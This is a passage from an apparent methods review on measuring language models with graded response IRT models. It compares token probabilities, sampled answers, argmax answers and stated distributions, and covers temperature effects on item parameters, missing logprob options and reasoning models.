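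These results favour an explanation that combines reading position, answer format and model age. Agreement was near-perfect in 2026 because probabilities read where the model produces its digit have to match the digits sampled there. The format makes that position easy to find and ensures that nearly every reply has one. Model age probably matters mainly because newer models follow the format more reliably. None of these studies compares one model's probabilities at all three reading positions (the first token, after a fixed opening and in the JSON field) with its written answers to the same items.

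The structured format also changes what the researcher is measuring. When software permits only valid options, a model that would have refused or written a paragraph has to choose a digit. Its sampled answers then match its rescaled probabilities because the software has removed the alternatives, and both may differ from what the model would have written freely. This agreement is sufficient for a researcher who defines the respondent as the model under that exact prompt and format, but it may not show how a chatbot responds to ordinary users.

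Ahnert and colleagues advise against all methods based on token probabilities, but their evidence for ordinal items is weaker than that advice implies. On questions about vote choice, JSON answers predicted individuals' responses much better than first-token probabilities did. On the five-point items, the JSON answers' advantage was small and not statistically significant, and their distributions fitted slightly worse, as the table shows. The prompt may have contributed, since it told the models to give only the most probable option, which would tend to narrow the spread of answers. The study also judged each method by how well it matched human answers, but a method can represent a model accurately even when the model imitates people poorly.

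Agreement scales pose a particular problem for methods that read a single token, because these methods need each option to start with a different token. If the options are written as words, "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" start with the same token, so the first token can't separate the two ends of the scale. Labeling the options with digits avoids this problem.

### Why equal scores can hide different distributions

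A correlation between expected scores uses only one number per item from each source. In the table's invented example, the probabilities and the written answers have identical expected scores on three items, so their correlation is 1.

| Item | Source | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probabilities | .10 | .70 | .15 | .05 | 0 | 2.15 |
| | Written answers | 0 | .85 | .15 | 0 | 0 | 2.15 |
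| Second | Probabilities | .05 | .15 | .55 | .20 | .05 | 3.05 |
| | Written answers | 0 | .05 | .85 | .10 | 0 | 3.05 |
| Third | Probabilities | .02 | .08 | .20 | .60 | .10 | 3.68 |
| | Written answers | 0 | 0 | .32 | .68 | 0 | 3.68 |

The token probabilities put between .10 and .12 on the two extreme options of each item, which the written answers never use. On the second item, the two sources differ in where they place 30 per cent of the probability. A constant shift also leaves the correlation unchanged. If the written answers were half a point higher on every item, the correlation would still be 1, even though every item would look easier to agree with.

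Such differences can arise even when a model writes no answer. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested fourteen "decision models", a new type of language model that returns a probability for every point on a rating scale and generates no text. The models received the profiles of 100 real employees and answered 68 workplace questions on their behalf. The researchers turned each set of probabilities into a single answer in three ways: rounding the expected score, taking the most probable option, and drawing an option at random.

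The full vectors, averaged over the employees, were much closer to the distribution of human answers on each item than the rounded scores were. Rounding can select an option with a low probability. A vector of .20, .05, .10, .45 and .20 has an expected score of 3.40, which rounds to 3, although option 3 has a probability of only .10. The argmax is 4, and random draws reproduce the whole vector on average. Rounding, argmax and random draws would therefore produce three different data sets for a GRM from the same probabilities, and the choice among them would affect its outer thresholds most.

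## How does the choice change discrimination, thresholds and trait estimates?

A GRM fitted to the same language models can give different parameter estimates depending on whether the data are option probabilities, sampled answers or argmax answers. Sampling noise causes part of the difference. The three kinds of data also measure different things, because a response probability has two possible meanings in IRT.

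### Two readings of a response probability

Holland (1990), in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, names two interpretations of a response probability. In the "stochastic subject" interpretation, it is one respondent's own chance of giving an answer. In the random sampling interpretation, it is the share of respondents at a given trait level who give that answer.

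The first reading goes back to Georg Rasch, who in *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis* assigned a probability of a correct answer to each encounter between a subject and an item. In the review *Item Response Theory*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) connect each reading with a way of fitting the model. The stochastic-subject view treats every θ as an unknown number to estimate, while the random sampling view treats the θs as draws from a population and averages over that population. They cite Holland's opinion that the random sampling view may be the more solid basis for inference.

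With people, the stochastic subject is mostly a thought experiment. The review describes a person's "true score" in classical test theory as their average score over infinitely many administrations of the same test, assuming they forget the items each time. Language models come close to meeting that assumption.

Option probabilities therefore suit the stochastic-subject reading. Taken strictly, that reading also requires models with the same θ to have the same probability vector, which will rarely be true of real models. One sampled answer per item suits either reading. If models with the same θ have different vectors, the share that answers k is the average of their probabilities for k, and only that average has to match the GRM's curve for k.

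Argmax answers are compatible only with the random sampling reading. A model's argmax answer to a fixed prompt does not vary, so a fitted probability of .70 for an option at a given trait level can only mean that the option is the most probable one for about 70 per cent of models at that level.

According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), studies that replace survey participants with language models implicitly treat each persona as a draw from the people who match its description. On that assumption, a persona's probability vector describes a group, and its spread should resemble the disagreement within that group. The same paper cites Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), who found zero or near-zero variation in GPT-3.5's repeated answers to several nuanced social-science questions. Real groups disagree about such questions, so the vector can't be read as describing a group,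 at least for that model.

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, applied both readings to first-token probabilities on four-option reading, history and economics questions. They compared these probabilities with the share of human test takers who answered correctly, and then with the probability that an IRT model fitted to humans gives for a single average test taker. Both times they used the temperature that brought each language model closest to the human shares.

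The two targets differ. On an item with a discrimination of 1.5 and a threshold of −1, the average person (θ = 0) answers correctly with probability .82, but only about 75% of a standard normal population answers correctly. The difference hardly matters for the correlations across items that Säuberli and colleagues report, but it would matter to anyone who used group shares to estimate an individual's θ.

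### What temperature does to the item parameters

Temperature has an exact effect in the generalized partial credit model, where the log-odds of option k against option k − 1 are a(θ − δ_k). Sampling at temperature T raises every option probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. The rescaling cancels in the ratio of two options, so the log-odds become

(a/T)(θ − δ_k)

At temperature T, the discrimination becomes a/T, but the step parameters δ_k do not change. Each step parameter marks the trait level at which two neighbouring options are equally likely, and options that are equally likely at one temperature are equally likely at every other.

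A GRM with two categories behaves the same way, since its log-odds are a(θ − b). With three or more categories, the result is only approximate. A GRM threshold compares option k and above with the options below it, and sharpening a distribution can change how probability is split between these two groups. The table uses the worked item (a = 1.5) and gives the trait level at which a respondent has a 50% chance of answering k or higher.

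| Temperature | b₂ | b₃ | b₄ | b₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.66 | −1.14 | 0.23 | 2.05 |
| 1 | −2.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | −1.73 | −0.98 | −0.14 | 1.36 |
| Close to 0 | −1.61 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.34 |

The outer thresholds move most. Argmax data show where the most probable option changes, and the bottom row lists those points. Discrimination changes slightly less than it would if it were multiplied by 1/T. At T = 0.5, the log-odds of answering k or higher rise by 2.5 to 2.7 per unit of θ near the thresholds instead of 3, and at T = 2 they rise by about 0.8 instead of 0.75. The slopes also differ slightly between thresholds, so no GRM fits the tempered answers exactly.

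All this assumes that every model lies on the curve. Suppose instead that on a two-option item each model's log-odds are a(θ − b) + e, where e is the model's own departure on that item and has a standard deviation of σ across models. Averaging over the departures gives an apparent discrimination, by a standard approximation, of

a / √(T² + 0.35σ²)

Sampled answers at T = 1 and option probabilities follow this average curve, so with enough models they lead to the same discrimination. Lower temperatures lead to a different discrimination.

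| Item | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Argmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 1.70 |
| a = 1.5, σ = 1.5 | 1.12 | 1.48 | 1.70 |

At T = 1 the second item looks more than twice as discriminating as the first. In argmax data they look the same, because those data preserve only the ratio of a to σ. The argmax discrimination measures how consistently models with similar traits choose the same side, not how strongly they lean towards it. Someone who uses discriminations to pick items for a short questionnaire could therefore pick different items with argmax data than with T = 1 data.

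Changed discriminations can also reorder the respondents. In a 2PL model with fixed item parameters, θ depends on the average response weighted by discrimination. For example, one model might agree with two items with probabilities .80 and .40, and another with probabilities .60 and .90. The second model has the higher unweighted average (.75 against .60), but if the items' discriminations are 2 and 0.5, the first has the higher weighted average (.72 against .66).

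Takayama and Shimizu show the same thing on a set of MMLU questions about government and politics. Models with similar average probabilities had clearly different ability estimates, and models derived from Mistral formed a separate band. Weighting the average by discrimination nearly merged the bands. Takayama and Shimizu note that this merging follows from the estimating equation and is not evidence that the families respond alike.

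### What fixing the scale of θ hides

Suppose a researcher fits a generalized partial credit model to answers sampled at T = 1, then fits it again to answers sampled at T = 0.5. If the standard deviation of θ is fixed at 1 in both fits, every discrimination doubles and the traits stay the same, for models that lie on the curve. If the researcher fixes the average discrimination instead, the discriminations stay the same and the traits and step parameters spread out by a factor of two.

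Only the ratio of discrimination to temperature, a/T, enters the formula, so one data set can't show how much of an estimated discrimination of 3 comes from the item and how much from the decoding temperature. Wachter and colleagues' political study doesn't report a temperature, so nobody can compare its discriminations with those from another study.

The location of θ behaves similarly. If a new prompt layout raises every model's tendency to agree by the same amount on every item, a fit that keeps the average trait at zero will lower all the thresholds and leave the trait estimates unchanged. The θ estimates from two separate fits can therefore look stable even though every model answers differently.

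### When models differ in sharpness

A change that affects some models more than others does alter the trait estimates. Säuberli and colleagues found that the larger of their 18 instruction-tuned models tended to put almost all the probability on one option and needed higher temperatures to resemble human answers. They tested knowledge and reading questions, but similar differences between models are likely on questionnaires too. Models A and B would be a mild example.

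The next table uses three agree–disagree items with a discrimination of 1.5 and thresholds at −1, 0 and 1. The item parameters stay fixed, and the data are each model's exact probabilities. Making a model twice as sharp doubles its log-odds, as a temperature of 0.5 would, and making it half as sharp halves them, as a temperature of 2 would.

| True trait | Estimate, half as sharp | Estimate, ordinary | Estimate, twice as sharp |
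|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 2.00 | 3.14 |

Sharp models look more extreme than they are, and flat models look more moderate. A sharp model with a true trait of 1 gets a higher estimate than a flat model with a true trait of 2. Collecting more answers would not correct this, since a thousand draws from each model would converge on these same estimates. A study that leaves every model at its provider's default temperature may add such differences to those the models already have.

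In Fei and colleagues' multiple-choice study, adding a separate sharpness parameter hardly improved the prediction of held-out choices. This is only weak evidence that the parameter is unnecessary, because the accuracy of predicted choices is a poor way to detect sharpness. For a given trait, sharpness doesn't affect which option is most probable.

Whether sharpness should count towards the trait depends partly on how the trait is defined. On the worked item, a temperature of 0.5 moved Model A's estimate from 0.41 to 0.63, about two thirds of the way to Model B's 0.75. Most of the difference between the two models therefore comes from how concentrated their probabilities are on "agree". A researcher who wants θ to measure the direction and strength of an attitude may want to exclude this.

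### What argmax answers remove

Sharpness does not affect argmax answers, because changing a model's temperature never changes its most probable option. But taking the argmax also removes the other differences between models A and B on this item. Both answer 4, so only items on which their top options differ can separate them.

The extreme options are the most likely to be missing from the data. If forty models with probabilities like Model A's, .02 on option 1 and .10 on option 5, each give one sampled answer, option 5 will almost certainly appear at least once, but option 1 will be missing 45 per cent of the time. Both options are always missing from the argmax record.

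How an unused option affects the thresholds depends on its position. When no model chooses the top option, b₅ has no finite estimate, just as the judge that never rated below 3 had no finite estimates for its lowest thresholds. When no model chooses option 3 but some choose 2 and 4, b₃ and b₄ take the same value. Merging the empty option with a neighbour lets the software run but leaves the item with fewer thresholds than the questionnaire has steps.

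An option that appears only once still leaves its threshold poorly estimated. If one model in forty answers 1, the log-odds of that answer have a standard error of about 1.0. With a discrimination of 1.5, the standard error of b₂ is then about 0.7, even if every trait is known exactly.

A weak item can show high discrimination in argmax data. If the worked item's discrimination were 0.6 instead of 1.5, options 2, 3 and 4 would not be the most probable at any trait level. Models on the GRM's curve would have an argmax of 1 below θ = −0.25 and 5 above it, so the item would appear to separate the two groups perfectly, though it barely distinguishes them. The full effect is probably rare, because real vectors seldom concentrate probability at both ends of the scale as this case requires.

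Thresholds also become unstable when discrimination is low, whichever type of data is used. Software commonly estimates a slope (the discrimination) and an intercept, and the threshold is minus the intercept divided by the slope. With an intercept of −0.5, slopes of 0.10 and 0.05 give thresholds of 5 and 10, yet the response curves barely differ over the range of the models' trait values. Takayama and Shimizu, whose MMLU data were mostly probabilities, obtained a slope of exactly zero for 3,697 of 14,042 questions and left those questions' difficulties undefined. Their fit did not allow negative slopes, so the 3,697 probably include questions on which stronger models did worse.

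### Noise weakens correlations, but an IRT model expects it

A common worry is that a single sampled answer is so noisy that it must bias the discriminations downwards. This is true of correlations. Plisiecki and colleagues note that sampling noise weakens all the reliabilities and correlations in their study of 206 open-weight models. (They add that it can only pull a correlation towards zero, so it could not have produced the opposite signs they found for base and post-trained models.)

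The effect on factor loadings follows from the earlier breakdown of that group's questionnaire data into shared variance, item-specific variance and noise. With the same items, a typical loading would rise from .62 with single answers to .83 with exact expected scores on the distress scale, and from .47 to .63 on the warmth scale.

A GRM models the probability of each answer, so it already accounts for randomness in single draws. If a respondent has a .60 probability of answering 4, the model already includes a .40 probability of some other answer. Using single draws makes the estimated discrimination less precise, but doesn't bias it towards zero when there are many respondents, provided that the GRM is right and the answers to different items are independent given the trait. Correcting the estimate for unreliability would therefore adjust for the same randomness twice.

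Takayama and Shimizu compared the two kinds of data in a simulation, though with right-or-wrong items rather than graded ones. They simulated 100 respondents and 100 items with a single underlying ability, and used the same 2PL curves to produce an exact probability and one random answer for each respondent and item. The first principal component of the correlations between items explained all of the variation for the probabilities and 49 per cent for the random answers.

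The correlations for the random answers were tetrachoric, which corrects for the coarseness of right-or-wrong scoring but not for the randomness of the answers. The average discrimination was about 1 on the paper's scale, which implies that the ability accounts for about half the variance underlying each answer, so a first component of 49 per cent is roughly what theory predicts. When half of the respondents supplied probabilities and half supplied answers, the first component accounted for 99 per cent. A near-perfect first component may therefore reflect the format of the data more than the questionnaire.

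An IRT model's estimate of each language model's θ still contains error, which carries into later analyses. If a study correlates these estimates with model size, for example, the errors weaken the correlation. A scale reliability of .87 would shrink a true correlation of .50 to about .47.

### Probability weights in software that averages over the trait

Standard IRT programs usually take the random sampling view and average over a distribution of traits. With sampled answers this is a sound method. If a researcher enters option probabilities as fractional weights that add up to one per item, each respondent contributes

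log ∫ exp(Σ_j C_j(θ)) f(θ) dθ

where C_j(θ) is the weighted criterion for item j and f is the trait distribution. The logarithm now stands outside an integral, so averaging this expression over many possible sampled answers gives a different result from inserting the average answer. The estimates can differ even with an unlimited number of respondents.

The likely direction is easiest to see in a linear version of the problem (a derivation for this purpose, not a published result). Let each answer contain shared variance λ², item-specific variance s² and sampling noise σ². A respondent's average over J single answers then has the variance λ² + (s² + σ²)/J. IRT software in effect knows how noisy a single answer should be, subtracts (s² + σ²)/J and recovers λ². With exact probabilities the variance is only λ² + s²/J. The software subtracts the same amount as before and ends up with

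λ² − σ²/J

It corrects for noise that the data do not contain, and so underestimates how strongly the items relate to the trait. With the variance shares from Plisiecki and colleagues' data, the loadings on a twelve-item scale would be about 5 per cent too low for distress and 9 per cent too low for warmth. On a four-item scale, they would be 15 and 29 per cent too low.

Giving each vector a very large weight overcorrects, because the software then subtracts almost nothing and leaves s²/J in the estimate as if it were shared variance. The four-item loadings would be about 5 and 18 per cent too high. The right weight depends on how large the item-specific differences are, so no single weight suits every scale.

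Both errors shrink as the questionnaire gets longer. This agrees with the review by Chen, Li and colleagues, which reports that the two ways of handling the trait converge, in a certain sense, as the numbers of respondents and items both grow. The linear version ignores that, in the GRM, the concentration of each vector also carries information about the discrimination. If most models are sharper than the fitted curve, this could partly offset or reverse the underestimate.

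Estimating each trait as a parameter avoids the integral but has the short-questionnaire problems described earlier. Another way to avoid the integral is to draw one answer per item from each vector, fit the GRM with ordinary software, and repeat with new draws. Each simulated data set has a proper likelihood, and averaging the estimates over many of them removes most of the noise from the draws.

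### The same models measured both ways on MMLU

Takayama and Shimizu made the only direct comparison on real data, using the 22 models they found on both MMLU leaderboards. They fixed the item parameters at the values from their combined fit and estimated each model's ability in each of the 57 subjects three times: from the probability of the correct option, from whether the generated answer was correct, and from both together.

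The generated answers tended to give higher ability estimates than the probabilities did, so adding them to the probabilities raised the combined estimates. Adding them also raised the typical standard error from 0.13 to 0.18.

To find the source of the shift, Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities into argmax answers by taking each model's most probable option. The accuracy of these argmax answers was much closer to the accuracy of the generated answers than the average probability had been. This is expected because the second leaderboard generated its answers at temperature 0. Takayama and Shimizu conclude that the difference between probabilities and argmax answers explains a substantial part of the overall gap.

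The remaining differences between the two leaderboards varied in size and even in direction across individual models and subjects. Both leaderboards included five worked examples before each question, but they formatted their prompts differently, and a shared model name doesn't guarantee the same version of the model. These data can't separate those causes.

The shift was visible only because the item parameters stayed fixed. More than 6,000 models with probability data had largely determined those parameters, so the generated answers were in effect the output of sharper models on a scale built for flatter ones. If the two kinds of data had been fitted separately, each with average ability set to zero, the difficulties and discriminations would have absorbed the part of the shift common to all models.

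The upward shift depends on these being knowledge questions. Argmax answers raise a model's score when the correct option is usually the most probable one, and lower it when a wrong option is. An agree–disagree item has no correct option, so argmax answers can move an expected score either way, towards the model's most probable answer. Model A moves from 3.68 up to 4, while a model with an expected score of 2.32 whose most probable answer is "disagree" moves down to 2. On a questionnaire, argmax answers are more likely to make models on opposite sides of an issue appear further apart, without changing the average.

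## What can be used when the model reasons first or its probabilities are hidden?

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of the most capable ones don't provide any token probabilities. A researcher can still fit a GRM to their answers, but has to know what the remaining data describe.

### Averaging over reasoning texts

A model that reasons first has no single set of option probabilities for an item. Its answer doesn't directly follow the question, so, as Takayama and Shimizu note, the probability of an option isn't available as a direct next-token probability. The probability of a final answer is an average over all the reasoning texts the model might write:

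P(Y = k) = Σ_r P(r) P(Y = k | r)

Here r is one reasoning text, P(r) is the probability that the model writes it, and P(Y = k | r) is the probability of option k at the answer position after that text. The text often already contains a conclusion, so P(Y = k | r) may be close to 0 or 1 even if the model's answers vary across reasoning texts.

Suppose a model can write only three texts about the immigration item. The last column of the table gives the trait estimate from each vector, computed with the worked item's parameters (a = 1.5, thresholds at −2, −1, 0 and 1.5).

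| Reasoning text | Chance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score | Trait estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses the law | .50 | 0 | 0 | .02 | .95 | .03 | 4.01 | 0.77 |
| Weighs both sides | .30 | 0 | .03 | .94 | .03 | 0 | 3.00 | −0.50 |
| Stresses harm to families | .20 | .04 | .94 | .02 | 0 | 0 | 1.98 | −1.52 |
| Average | | .008 | .197 | .296 | .484 | .015 | 3.30 | −0.09 |

If a researcher reads the probabilities only once, the model will seem almost certain, and the trait estimate will depend on which reasoning it happened to write. The reading looks like an exact probability vector but contains little more information than one sampled answer.

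When the model reasons first, researchers can repeat the request and average the option probabilities. They don't need access to the reasoning, because each request samples a new reasoning text. They must average probabilities rather than logits, because averaging logits would let a single text that gives an option almost no probability nearly eliminate that option.

Counting final answers gives the same averages in the long run, and in this example it is almost as precise. A single final answer has a variance of 0.68, of which 0.63 comes from differences between the reasoning texts, and reading the probabilities removes only the other 0.05. With ten texts, the standard error of the expected score is 0.25 from averaged probabilities and 0.26 from counted answers. Token probabilities therefore lose most of the precision advantage they have for direct answers when the reasoning determines the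 answer.

Rare options are an exception. With 100 texts, the estimated probability of option 1 has a standard error of .0016 from averaging probabilities and .0089 from counting answers. Averaging also helps more when the reasoning leaves the model undecided. If every text led to the same option probabilities, a single text would be enough to get them exactly.

This also affects the near-perfect agreement that Contreras found between token probabilities and sampled answers, since two of the seven models reasoned first. If Contreras took the probabilities from the same replies as the answers, and the reasoning had already settled those answers, the two measures were almost certain to agree for these two models.

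### Which interfaces return token probabilities?

As of late 2026, OpenAI provides token probabilities only for answers without reasoning. In its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, the company tells developers to remove the parameters that request token probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so neither provides token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do.

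Token probabilities obtained with reasoning switched off describe how GPT-6.1 Terra answers immediately, which may differ from how it answers after reasoning. A study that uses Terra's probabilities without reasoning and Astra's sampled answers with reasoning therefore compares the two models under different conditions.

OpenAI's restriction also covers temperature, so researchers can't control how strongly sampling favors a reasoning model's most probable answers. The samples may not come from the full distribution either. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports that earlier models accepted only 0.98 for top_p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With that cut-off, Model A could never answer 1, because the probabilities of its other four options already add up to .98. This is one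 user's account and may not hold for current models, but a hidden setting like this could exclude a rare option however many samples researchers draw.

When OpenAI returns probabilities, it returns them for at most the 20 most probable tokens at each position. In the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user shows a request for probabilities working with GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI has scheduled that model for shutdown on 23 October 2026, according to its developer reference page *Create chat completion*. The main versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 follow on 14 January 2027. After that, nobody will be able to repeat a study of these models' token probabilities through this interface.

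For other providers, the evidence is older and less direct. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) lists which of 18 models returned token probabilities between June and October 2025 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. Six did: DeepSeek V3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5. Claude Sonnet 4 and the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 3 models did not.

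Several models in the second group have open weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them and read the probability of every token. Whether a hosted version returns these probabilities depends on the host as well as the model. Nebius and DeepInfra are both listed as hosts for Llama 3.3, which returned probabilities, and for Gemma 3 27B, which didn't.

Google offers Gemini through its own interface and through one that imitates OpenAI's. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through the OpenAI-style interface. A reply confirmed that this interface did not yet support them. The thread does not show whether Google's own interface does, and the 2025 list does not show what Anthropic, Mistral or DeepSeek offer directly in late 2026.

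### When an option is missing from the list

If an option isn't among the returned tokens, its probability is between zero and the lowest returned probability. Treating it as zero causes little bias when the options have nearly all the probability, but the bias can be large when most of the probability is on other words.

Suppose the list contains option 3 with a probability of .020 and option 4 with .010, but not options 1, 2 and 5. The least probable token on the list has a probability of .004. Setting the missing options to zero and rescaling gives .67 for option 3 and .33 for option 4, with an expected score of 3.33. But each missing option could have a probability of up to .004, so the true expected score could be from 2.95 to 3.53.

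If S is the total raw probability of the listed options and p is the lowest probability on the list, a single missing option can have a rescaled probability of at most

p / (S + p)

In the example, this bound is .004/.034, or .12. If the listed options had a total probability of .99 and the lowest listed probability were .0001, the bound would be about .0001. Researchers can compute it for each cell from data they already have.

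Assigning zero probability to missing options makes a model's answers look more concentrated than they are. When the missing options are at the ends of the scale, the zeros also push the outer thresholds of a GRM too far out. The bias differs between models because those that tend to open with a sentence leave less probability for the digits. Some apparent differences in sharpness may therefore come from the length of the list.

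### Why identical requests return different probabilities

Even a complete vector can change when a researcher repeats a request exactly. A language model's arithmetic involves rounding, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the operations. That order depends partly on which other prompts the graphics processor is handling at the time.

*Beyond Reproducibility* measured the effect with four open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of processor. Each test prompt was a question from MMLU and ran 50 times alongside 1 to 15 other prompts. About 90 per cent of the token probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and roughly 1 per cent varied by 5 percentage points. These figures are reassuring mainly because about 90 per cent of the probabilities were below .1, where little variation is possible.

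The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the probability, but the probabilities did not. Under the softmax formula, a small change d in an option's logit changes its probability p by roughly p(1 − p)d, so a logit change of 0.1 moves a probability of .50 by .025 and one of .99 by only .001. Repeated readings will therefore differ most on attitude items where the model's probability is spread across several options.

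The variation increased with the number of prompts processed together, but hardly differed between processors or between versions of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model ran on a single processor, which the researchers consider the best case. The study did not test commercial services, which often spread a model over several processors. GPT-4 Turbo's varying probabilities, mentioned earlier, show that such services are affected too.

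Answers from a hosted model may also vary if identical requests reach different hosts, because the hosts may run slightly different versions of the model. Samway and colleagues list three hosts for Llama 4 Maverick, and at least two of them ran it in an eight-bit number format, which rounds more coarsely than the 16-bit format tested in *Beyond Reproducibility*.

When the model answers directly, averaging a few readings should make this noise small compared with the differences between models. The noise is harder to bound when the model reasons first, because a tiny change in one probability can alter an early word, and the reasoning may then reach a different conclusion. *Beyond Reproducibility* compared runs only up to the first word that differed, so its figures exclude this effect. A reasoning model's final answer may vary much more than the probabilities in that study did, even at temperature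 0.

### A study that mixed the two inputs

Samway and colleagues used both token probabilities and sampled answers because probabilities were available for only some of their models. They generated 144 scenarios with GPT-4.1 in which a government limits a human right, translated them into seven other languages, and asked eleven models to rate each government action from 1 ("strongly reject") to 5 ("strongly endorse"). For six models, they rescaled the token probabilities of the digits 1 to 5. For the other five (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 3 235B and two Mistral models), they drew ten answers at temperature 1. They did not fit an IRT model.

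Temperature 1 was the right choice because it leaves the model's distribution unchanged. But each model has only one kind of data, so any difference between the two groups could come from the models or from the kind of data.

In the earlier example, Model A's rescaled first-token probabilities give an expected score of 3.68, while its written answers, including those that begin with a sentence, average 3.20. The corresponding trait estimates on the worked item are 0.41 and −0.19, so two copies of the same model would appear 0.60 apart if one interface returned probabilities and the other didn't. In a GRM, this gap would appear as a real difference in attitude, and adding respondents would not remove it if the interface always determined which kind of data was used.

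Joint estimation can combine token probabilities and sampled answers, but only if the two kinds of data have the same mean. Takayama and Shimizu advise keeping the prompt, the rescaling of the options, the extraction of answers and the sampling settings comparable. Samway and colleagues could also have drawn ten answers from each of the six models with probabilities. That would have given them the same kind of data for all eleven models and shown whether the two kinds agreed for those six.

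Unequal noise can also be mistaken for a difference between models. The study used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how closely each model's ratings matched its free-text responses. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most .69 in natural-log units. Comparing Model A's exact vector with ten draws from the same vector gives an average divergence of about .06. If the researchers calculated the divergence separately for each scenario, sampling noise alone would make the models with sampled ratings look slightly less consistent. Pooling all the scenarios first would make the effect negligible.

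The paper states that it compared ratings and free text only for the six models with token probabilities, but its discussion of the results also covers Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3. A smaller comparison with four human raters on 20 scenarios includes all eleven models. On average, the six models with probabilities rated the actions .24 points higher than the humans did, and the other five rated them .21 points higher.

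This similarity is weak evidence that the input made no difference, partly because the comparison probably did not use the full probabilities. Every model's average rating is a whole number divided by 20, which would be extremely unlikely if the ratings were expected scores. The researchers probably used one whole-number answer per scenario, such as the most probable option. Even then, the inputs are not equivalent, because the most frequent answer in ten draws can differ from the most probable option. If a model splits .55 to .45 between two options, the less probable one will be drawn more often in 26 per cent of such samples and tie in another 23 per cent.

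### Asking the model to state a distribution

When an interface hides token probabilities, a researcher can ask the model to write a percentage for each option. This works with almost any model, including one that reasons first, and the percentages have the same form as a probability vector. But they are generated text and may not match how often the model gives each answer.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, compared the two by asking Llama 3.3 70B which of 300 airports a traveller leaving Indianapolis would fly to. For the single choices, they asked the model 300 times to name one destination.

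| | Temperature | Destinations covered | Share of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single choices | 0.2 | 1 | 100% |
| Single choices | 1.0 | 2 | 100% |
| Stated distributions | 0.2 | 35 | 58% |
| Stated distributions | 1.0 | 34 | 46% |

At temperature 1, the model chose Chicago O'Hare 97 per cent of the time and Chicago Midway 3 per cent. Huang and colleagues conclude that repeated choices do not capture the structure of the distribution, and that stated distributions express the model's beliefs about all the outcomes.

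That conclusion should be reversed if the goal is to measure how the model itself answers. Draws at temperature 1 come from the model's own output distribution, so the 97 per cent is a good estimate of how often it chooses O'Hare under that prompt. The stated distributions put only 46 per cent on their top five destinations combined, so O'Hare's share must be far below 97 per cent. They may be a reasonable forecast of where many different travellers would go, but they describe the model's choices poorly. Their wider spread would be an advantage only if the model's actual choices were equally spread out.

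In the text, Huang and colleagues attribute the figure of 35 destinations to a single request, but the notes to their table describe a count over about 20 requests. In their main experiment with the same departure city, the first stated distribution covered 19 destinations, and twenty together covered 32. Stated distributions also vary when the model repeats the task. Across their main contexts, only 36 of 74 pairs had the same top five destinations.

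Temperature also affects the two inputs differently. It directly sharpens or flattens the distribution from which single choices are sampled. When a model states a distribution, temperature changes how much the written percentages vary between samples, but their averages can stay much the same. The simple relation between temperature and discrimination therefore doesn't apply to stated distributions. If models state wider distributions than their answers show, a GRM will treat their responses as more spread out and may produce lower discrimination estimates, even if the items separate their actual answers well.

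Stated distributions have predicted people's survey answers well. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tested 15 models on 92 questions about science, public opinion and values. They did not use an IRT model. They compared stated distributions, averaged over three requests, with five answers to the same prompt at temperature 0.7 and with one answer to each of five paraphrased prompts. For the five models in the main results, agreement with human response distributions averaged 80.1 out of 100 for stated distributions, 64.0 for repeated answers and 64.1 for paraphrases.

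Part of this gap comes from estimating a distribution from only five answers, sampled at a temperature that made them less varied. For OLMo 2 7B, the smallest of the five models, stated distributions did slightly worse than repeated answers. Most of the advantage disappeared after the researchers corrected all three methods using human data, with averages of 85.1, 84.6 and 84.6.

These results support using stated distributions when θ describes a group of people and the model's task is to forecast their answers, but give little support for doing so when the respondent is the model itself. Huang and colleagues had practical reasons to avoid the alternatives, since they had 300 options whose names spanned several tokens. A questionnaire with five numbered options has neither problem. If the model's token probabilities are hidden, repeated answers are affordable and come from the distribution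 the researcher wants to measure.

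## How can a researcher check the choice on a given questionnaire?

If the models return token probabilities, a researcher can also sample answers to the same items and see whether the choice matters. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models measured both ways, but on leaderboards with different prompts. They note that a more direct test would need both kinds of response from the same fixed model versions, under matched prompts and sampling conditions. Running such a test on a questionnaire takes fairly little compute.

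### Collecting the paired data

The researcher should ask each item in a new conversation. QSTN, the survey software by Kreutner and colleagues, can also ask all the items in one conversation or in a single prompt. But then the model's sampled answer to one item becomes part of the context for the next, so the probabilities for later items are no longer conditioned on a fixed prompt.

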